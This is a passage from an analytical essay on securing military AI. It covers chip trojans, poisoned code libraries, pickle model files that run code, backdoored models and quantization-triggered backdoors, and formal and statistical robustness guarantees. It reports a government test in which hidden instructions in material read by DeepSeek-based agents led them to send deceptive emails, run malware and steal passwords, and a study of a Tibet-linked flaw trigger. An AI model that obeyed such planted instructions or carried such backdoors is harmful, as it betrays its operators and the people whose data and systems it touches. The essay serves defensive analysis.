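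Graham's argument that a factory would find tampering too difficult has weakened. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a malicious circuit about as small as a single logic gate, one of a chip's basic building blocks. The circuit gathered electric charge when a program repeated an unusual operation, then gave that program full control. Ordinary test programs did not trigger it. Smith and Ingram warn that similar hardware in AI processors could corrupt or leak a model. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in a weapon, though few people would be able to find one.

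### Where chips come from now

The Pentagon still doesn't know where all its chips come from. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reports that the government's main purchasing database lists the United States as the origin of nearly all the $1.3 billion of microcircuits the department bought directly between 2020 and 2024. The database does not record the origin of parts inside larger products. The department estimates that companies overseas carry out 88 percent of the world's microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

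Officials have spent five years tracing the suppliers of the F-35 fighter. By April 2025 they knew the origin of the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of its roughly 40,000 parts. For the lower tiers, which supply components and raw materials, they estimated that they had this information for less than 10 percent. GAO recommended that the department try requiring contractors to provide it, a recommendation GAO still listed as open in January 2026. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposes to bar agencies, starting in December 2027, from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese-made chips, but agencies could keep the equipment they already have.

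The army usually has less choice of chip supplier for a neural network than for simpler electronics. For some specialised military circuits, the Pentagon uses accredited suppliers and factories in the United States, and a radar altimeter can run on an old, simple chip from such a factory. A neural network usually needs a recent commercial processor, which only a few companies make.

### Code that strangers maintain

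A signature check at start-up verifies the firmware in the example drone's camera, radio and flight computer. The software that trains and runs the network is harder to control because many more people contribute to it.

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) put together a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI. Those projects rely on other packages, which rely on still others, 11,508 in all. The total came to about 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million were in the 48 projects. A developer who chose those projects would therefore also bring in nearly four lines of other code for each line in them.

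Most of this code would run on the servers where the army collects pictures, trains the network and prepares updates, and would never be installed on a small drone. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines are general infrastructure, such as software for managing servers, which a conventional data centre needs too. Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much unread code an AI developer trusts, but they did not measure a conventional system for comparison, so their figures don't show how much of that code is due to AI.

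Attackers have repeatedly compromised such libraries. In late 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index from which Python programmers install software. It had the same name as a component of the test versions of PyTorch, a popular library for training networks. As Smith and Ingram explain, the installation program installed the public copy instead of the genuine component, and the malicious package collected user names and private files from developers' computers.

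A case in December 2024 was more similar to that of the example drone. Ultralytics publishes software for the YOLO family of object detectors, and its library had been downloaded tens of millions of times. Attackers exploited the automated system that builds its releases and published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. They could instead have stolen training pictures or altered finished models.

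Early in 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the attackers got in through a component of its build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys for cloud services and servers. They don't say how many victims there were. An army that had installed this release on a connected server could have lost the keys to its whole training system.

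All three attacks used ordinary malware against the people and computers that produce learned systems, so the weights' resistance to malware made no difference. An army can partly protect itself by building models on a closed network and by waiting a few weeks before installing new releases, since other users may discover any malware in them first. But waiting also delays security fixes.

### Model files that run code when opened

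Downloading a model can be as dangerous as downloading a program. For years, most PyTorch models came in pickle, a Python format for saving almost any kind of data. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data. Some steps call a function named in the file, because some data can't be rebuilt without one. An attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the file, before the network processes any input.

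In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that could run malicious code in this way. Smith and Ingram note that such models were still appearing there in early 2025. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two whose unusual compression had kept the site's scanner from flagging them as unsafe. It isn't known how many people had opened them.

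By April 2025, the company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million collections of model files on Hugging Face and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. Many were probably harmless, since a scanner can flag a file just because it calls an unusual function.

Safer formats remove the steps altogether. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format lists the name, type, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. Developers can also restrict pickle to a short list of harmless functions, which PyTorch made its default in January 2025. That April, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in older versions that let malicious code run despite the restriction, so a format that cannot name functions is the better choice.

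Some models still need their publisher's code to run, and storing the weights in a safe file format doesn't make that code safe. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2026 study that found ways to run outside code throughout the software people use to load shared models. Safe formats also protect only the computer that loads the file. A file with no code in it can still contain a network trained to ignore trucks with white triangles, and it will load without a warning.

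### A model's ancestors

Suppose the army downloads a vehicle detector and wants to know where it came from. Its publisher may have made the detector by fine-tuning an older model, training it to imitate a larger one (distillation), or averaging the weights of several (merging). Each of those models has its own training data and may also derive from earlier models. An attacker who planted a backdoor in any of them might have affected the detector.

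The army can rarely trace all this through public records. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research showing that information about the origin of models on Hugging Face is often incomplete and seldom signed. Tracing a problem forwards, from a dataset to the models trained on it, is just as hard. When Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of pictures, they recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody had a list of those models. If a collection turned out to contain poisoned pictures of trucks, an army would have the same trouble identifying which of its detectors had been trained on it.

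Conventional software can be checked with a reproducible build. The supplier provides the source code, and an independent party converts it into a program with the same tools. If the result matches the supplied program bit for bit, the supplier added nothing during the conversion, and reviewers can concentrate on the source code.

Training usually can't be checked in this way, because two runs with the same pictures and settings tend to produce different weights. One reason is rounding. A graphics processor performs thousands of additions at once, and their order can vary. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, the order can change the result:

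$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, the computer loses the 1 when it rounds. Rounding differences in training are normally far smaller, but they build up over millions of steps. A mismatch between the supplier's weights and the army's own therefore doesn't prove tampering.

Engineers can often repeat a small network's training exactly if they fix the random choices and the order of calculation and use the same hardware and software. Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is therefore too strong for such networks. Training this way takes longer, and the supplier must hand over all its training images and settings. An army could demand reproducible training for a drone's detector, but hardly for a large commercial language model.

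Versions of a learned system are also harder to compare than versions of conventional software. A reviewer can read the ten lines a programmer changed in an artillery program. But when a contractor retrains the detector for an hour, nearly every weight may change slightly, and the reviewer can't tell from a list of five million changed numbers which vehicles the new version will miss.

### The contractor and the compressed model

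A contractor who fine-tunes the detector can do everything the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* can, and also sees the army's pictures. Ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor, so the army can ask for the contractor's data and training program and repeat the training. This is practical for a small network, but the army also has to check the data.

The army can also set off a hidden attack itself when it compresses the network for the drone. Suppose the compression program rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01. A weight of 0.1249 becomes 0.12, while one of 0.1251 becomes 0.13, so rounding widens the gap between them from 0.0002 to 0.01. An attacker who knows how the program rounds can choose weights that make the network behave normally before compression but differently afterwards. Smith and Ingram cite several experiments with such attacks on object detectors and language models.

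A backdoor detector that examines only the full-size network could miss such an attack, so the army has to run it on the compressed version too. The compression itself is easy to verify. It normally gives the same output every time, so a second team can repeat it and check that the two outputs match.

### Commercial and foreign models

An army can train a drone's detector, but few can afford to train a language model as capable as the best commercial ones. The Pentagon gets the models for Maven and GenAI.mil from a handful of companies. A break-in or mistake at one of these companies may affect many offices at once.

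The supplier can also change the model without hostile intent. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between two versions released three months apart. Developers could still choose the earlier version at the time, contrary to what Cesarano and Monperrus write, but OpenAI later withdrew it. An office that has tested its instructions and filters with one version has to test them again with the next. A contract can guarantee notice of changes, or a frozen copy on the army's own servers.

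A dispute between a supplier and its customer may also threaten access to a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic went to court. Offices that relied on Claude had to consider how they would work without it, even though nobody had hacked anything.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence because the supplier can't change or withdraw a copy the army already has. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable ones. Chinese developers have also released versions of YOLO, so foreign origin is a concern for drones as well as office systems. If the army runs a downloaded model on a closed network, its questions and documents don't reach China, as they could through the supplier's own website or app. The closed network doesn't change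 what the model learned in training.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. In one experiment, the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and the testers hid malicious instructions in the material the models read. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model followed those instructions on average 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

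This is a good reason not to let those DeepSeek models handle an enemy's messages unsupervised. But the centre found poor resistance to prompt injection, not a planted backdoor, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. The centre also belongs to a government that competes with China and wants other countries to use American models, so a test by a neutral laboratory would be valuable.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 had something more like a trigger. When asked to write programs, the model produced serious security flaws in 19 percent of them for ordinary requests, but in 27 percent when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this. The model may have picked up the association as a side effect of being trained to follow Chinese political rules.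 A soldier using a flawed program would be just as exposed whether or not the behavior was planned, and ordinary tests would not reveal the problem unless they mentioned Tibet.

### Signatures, inventories and training at home

A digital signature on a model file would stop someone from replacing the model on its way to the drones, but not from tampering with it before the supplier signs it. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the LiteLLM attack in similar terms, and point out that a backdoored model from a compromised training centre could carry valid signatures too.

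Suppliers can also provide a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of components. If someone discovers that a library is malicious, the owner can use the inventory to find which systems contain it instead of searching every computer, but the inventory won't reveal that the library is malicious. An inventory for a model should also list its parent models and training data. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, current proposals describe individual models and datasets but don't connect them into a complete lineage. Companies also have reasons to leave things out, such as trade secrets, licences and fear of lawsuits, and an army can't easily detect an omission by looking at the model's weights.

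An army that trains its own network does not have to trust a contractor or a pretrained model of unknown origin. This is realistic for a small vehicle detector if the army has enough of its own pictures to start from random weights. If it has only a few thousand, a public model retrained on them will probably recognise trucks better, and the army has to weigh that accuracy against the risk of an inherited backdoor. Even a network trained from scratch depends on purchased processors, public code libraries and the honesty of the people who label the pictures.

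## Proving, testing and repairing each kind of system

An army can check every part it buys and still not know how the finished system will behave under attack. For hand-written code, the strongest evidence is a mathematical proof. DARPA tried this on aircraft in the 2010s in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its engineers used formal methods, techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the steps of the proof.

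### Attacks on two aircraft

HACMS used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Professional hackers attacked both before the engineers changed anything. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers had six weeks, all the documentation and the source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that they broke into the helicopter within an hour.

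The engineers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for a message. Attackers often use such errors to run their own code. They also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks with full access to the new code but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

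The next test began with an attacker already inside. Both aircraft had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station, and a separate flight computer. On the mission computer the engineers installed seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program may read, change or send. They used it to divide the computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and the other for ordinary Linux and the camera software. The engineers gave the hackers administrator rights in the Linux partition, which let them run any code there. After six weeks the hackers could wreck the camera software, but they had not escaped the partition or disturbed the flight.

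In February 2017 the team attacked the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick disabled some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

A team's failure to break in during six weeks is only moderate evidence of security, since a state could spend years trying. The proof about seL4 is stronger evidence because it covers every program that an attacker could run in the partition. But the proof took a lot of work. The microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that the designers spent two person-years writing the microkernel and 11 proving it correct, plus nine improving their tools. The HACMS engineers therefore verified only the most critical parts and isolated the rest.

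### What the proofs left out

HACMS excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory, would violate that assumption. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the microkernel's proof also assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct. Klein and colleagues add that the proof doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets by timing its activity. They had proofs only for important parts of the aircraft, connected by an informal argument.

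The engineers also accepted that an enemy could jam the radio or steal an operator's credentials. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, so the software would carry out a thief's orders if the thief had the right keys. The attackers of Viasat's modems likewise sent their commands through an authorised system. Counterfeit navigation signals are another gap, because they can lead an aircraft to the wrong place even when its flight software follows its specification.

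Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), show how much such gaps matter. Researchers tested several compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in the description of the hardware. In the part that CompCert's designers had verified, about six processor-years of testing found none of the errors that the other compilers had.

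DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) claims that proving software correct "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, were more careful, warning that a proof holds only if its assumptions do. DARPA says the tools were later used in satellites and self-driving trucks, but admits that they are unpolished and hard to learn. Most weapons in service have no such proofs.

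### A network in the untrusted partition

The quadcopter's camera software drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. Its designers put the software in the untrusted partition and made sure that it couldn't interfere with the rest of the system, but they didn't try to prove that the boxes were right.

An army could do the same with the example drone's network and runtime. Malware that got in through a flaw in the runtime could then falsify reports of trucks but couldn't take over the flight controls. The partition protects an attack drone less well, because it lets false boxes through as well as true ones, and in the last few hundred metres the flight computer steers towards whatever the network has found. Klein and colleagues recommend that the trusted software check data from the camera, but ordinary code can check only simple things, such as whether a truck has jumped 50 metres between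 two frames.

HACMS also gave both aircraft a verified geofence, a small program that overrides the other programs if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. A geofence would keep a deceived drone away from a town ten kilometres behind the front, but it wouldn't stop the drone from hitting the wrong car inside the permitted area.

### Collision-avoidance networks

Researchers can also prove some things about networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units that replace negative sums with zero. Each network took in a few numbers, such as the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and produced advice on whether to turn.

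A unit of this kind either passes its sum on or outputs zero. If somebody knew which of the two every unit was doing, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

combinations, far too many to try. The Reluplex program starts without deciding what each unit does, and splits the problem into two cases only when it gets stuck. Most units never need a split. Earlier tools had managed only networks with 10 to 20 such units.

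With this program the researchers proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. The proofs cover every combination of speeds and courses in the stated range, which is more than any number of test flights could cover.

The engineers could write down what they wanted because distance and speed are numbers with a clear meaning. Nobody can write a similar rule for the example drone, because "report every truck" would require defining a truck in terms of pixel brightness. Engineers train a network because they don't have such a definition. Researchers therefore usually prove only that no small change to one particular picture will alter an image network's answer.

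### How large a network can be

The single-layer truck detector used earlier to explain pixel changes shows how such a proof works. It gave a picture a score of 1.5, and a positive score meant "truck". Its 10,000 weights had an average size of 0.01, so a change of up to 0.01 in every pixel can move the score by at most

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

The score must stay between 0.5 and 2.5, which proves that no change of this size can hide the truck. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, the range becomes −0.5 to 3.5 and the proof fails.

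In a deeper network, a program calculates such ranges layer by layer. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the program splits the problem into cases and recalculates. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, does this on a graphics processor. Its developers say it can handle image networks with millions of weights, roughly as many as a small drone's detector has.

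That figure applies only to narrow questions. The more an attacker may change the picture, the more units could be either on or off, and each of them can double the number of cases. The practical limit therefore depends on the size of both the change and the network. Verification "remains an open problem", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition allowed at most six hours for each set of questions, or 3.6 minutes per question in a set of 100. No one seems close to proving anything comparable about a large commercial language model.

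Rounding can also cause errors in verification. Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that were slightly out of bounds, so the judges could in principle have accepted both one tool's proof of a statement and another tool's disproof of it. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer does its arithmetic. An army would also have to verify the compressed network that runs on the drone, not just the full-size one.

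### Randomised smoothing

A different method, randomised smoothing, works on networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the picture is smaller than

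$$R = \frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the second most common label with probability $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

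Suppose that $s$ is 0.5 and that the network labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "truck" and 10 percent "nothing". Then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The guarantee holds because the noise hides small changes. An attacker who changes the picture by a total of $d$ shifts every noisy copy by $d$. If $d$ is small compared with $s$, the new set of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, the shift lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $d/s$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by the same amount. When $d$ is 0.64, $d/s$ is 1.28, so in that case each label gets half the votes and the guarantee ends.

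Cohen and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 49 percent of pictures in a standard 1,000-category test, with a guarantee that no total change below 0.5 would alter those labels. Each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample. The method is also slow. With 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames per second, the drone would have to run its network 30,000 times a second.

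### Paint and decoys

A radius of 0.64 is tiny compared with what an enemy can do with paint. In a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, it allows the attacker to change every pixel by 0.0064, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. A two-metre patch seen from a typical height fills about 36 by 36 pixels. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the total change is

$$\sqrt{36 \times 36 \times 0.5^2} = 18$$

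or 28 times the radius. To cover this patch with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 14, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. The truck would disappear in the noise.

Researchers have developed separate guarantees for patches. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues presented a method that covers different parts of a picture in turn and compares the network's answers. On a version of the same 1,000-category test, it guaranteed a correct label for about 62 percent of pictures against any square patch that filled 2 percent of the picture. Such a patch is much closer to the threat from a painted roof, but the designer must still assume a maximum patch size. A truck seen from high up may fill less than 2 percent of the frame, so a patch within the limit could cover it completely.

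Neither guarantee helps against a new decoy, because both concern whether an attacker can change the network's answer to a given picture, not whether that answer was right. If the network labels a wooden rocket launcher "launcher" in 90 percent of noisy copies of the picture, smoothing gives that wrong answer a radius of 0.64 too.

### Patching and retraining

A programmer who finds that a radio accepts messages longer than the space reserved for them can add a line of code that rejects such messages. A reviewer can confirm that the fix rejects every overlong message, including ones nobody has tried, and still accepts normal ones.

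When the example drone misses trucks with striped roofs, its engineers collect pictures of striped roofs and retrain the network. Suppose the old network found 1,900 of 2,000 test trucks and the new one finds 1,920. The new network may have found 80 trucks that the old one missed, but missed 60 that the old one found. If those 60 were all parked under trees, the retraining has replaced one weakness with another, and the overall score doesn't show it.

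Lohn and Hoffman, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, base a general argument on this difference. Lohn compares flaws in models to flaws in hardware, which owners often can't remove and have to work around. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains that a software flaw is often a mistake in the code, whereas a model's flaw may be a pattern that helps it get most answers right. He describes an antivirus program that had learned to associate certain strings of characters with harmless files. Researchers attached those strings to malware, and the program let it through. Its maker could train it to ignore the strings, but it might then miss more ordinary malware or block more harmless files.

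Hoffman also cites a 2020 study that defeated 13 published defences that their designers had all tested. Adversarial training has improved since then, but it still protects only against the kinds of change engineers train for.

One reply to CSET is that an exact patch is useless until somebody installs it. GAO described a weapon in which 19 of 20 known flaws had not been fixed, and Cofer and colleagues point out that certification rules often make software in vehicles hard to patch. By contrast, engineers can retrain a small model overnight and, because it is a single file, copy it onto a drone without changing the flight software. They can restore the old file if the new one does worse.

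The reply is right about speed, at least for cheap drones. On a bomber, a new model would probably wait in the same queue as other software, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires fresh testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. But fast replacement doesn't tell the army whether the new model has solved the problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network misses fewer than one striped truck in 1,000, engineers need

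$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

independent pictures of striped trucks without a single miss. Even then the result applies only to stripes like those in the pictures, and the enemy can repaint a truck in an afternoon.

Hoffman thinks that models in weapons are easier to defend than antivirus programs, because battles are intermittent and weapons change slowly. The war in Ukraine makes this doubtful for drones, whose developers constantly update their software as the enemy adapts. An army that can retrain weekly may stay ahead of an enemy that takes a month to find each new trick, but it has to keep paying for new pictures and tests, whereas a good patch for the radio is a one-time expense.

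Engineers can sometimes repair the code around a model instead. After reports of striped trucks, they could lower the drone's cut-off score from 0.8 to 0.5 on roads where the enemy has used stripes, and let the operator reject the extra false alarms. They could make this change in an hour and predict exactly how it would affect the results on any recorded video, though it wouldn't help detect trucks that score 0.1.

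### From GARD to SABER

In 2020 DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its most useful results were the testing tools it released to the public, though it did not produce a general guarantee of robustness. Armory, one of these tools, runs many combinations of attacks and defences under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, is a library of attacks and defences, and APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. These tools make it harder for designers to advertise defences they have tested only against weak attacks.

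GARD's tools mostly test models on a computer, as did IARPA's TrojAI programme for finding backdoors. A later DARPA programme, SABER, is meant to attack complete systems in the field. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two test vehicles: a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with a colour and a thermal camera. The attackers have to consider several sensors at once, and DARPA will vary how much they know about the system to measure how much that knowledge helps. DARPA also welcomed teams that specialise in ordinary hacking, so the tests may show whether breaking into the computer is easier than fooling the camera.

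SABER doesn't seem to have published any results. When it started, DARPA wrote that researchers had not demonstrated attacks on AI "in operational settings", and that the risks to AI on the battlefield were therefore largely unknown. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had a well-developed way to test AI systems already in service, according to DARPA. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore weak evidence that such systems are safe. HACMS engineers could compare the same aircraft before and after they rebuilt its software, but no public test of a learned weapon offers a similar comparison.

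### Rules for military AI

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security rules for AI. Section 1512 gave it 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy that addresses model tampering, model theft, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and other threats, and provides for testing and monitoring. Section 1513 orders security requirements for companies that supply AI to the department, covering risks such as dishonest staff, poisoned data and stolen weights. Another provision requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. It is unclear from public sources how much of this the Pentagon has done.

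The National Security Agency (NSA) has published advice but can't force most organisations to follow it. In April 2024, with partners including British and Australian agencies, it recommended that users of AI check the fingerprints and signatures of model files, restrict access to the weights and test a model again after every change. In May 2025 it added guidance on recording where training data come from and signing the data to reveal tampering. This advice deals well with replaced files and altered data, but it can do little about physical deception, such as a truck painted to fool the model.

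In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. It covers AI projects across the ministry from planning to disposal. Under NATO's principles for responsible use, adopted in 2021, members should test the safety, security and robustness of AI within clearly defined uses, but each country decides how.

None of these public documents appears to limit how many painted trucks a detector may miss, or to specify how long a hostile team must try to fool it. An army that wants such a standard has to put it in the contract and pay for the tests.
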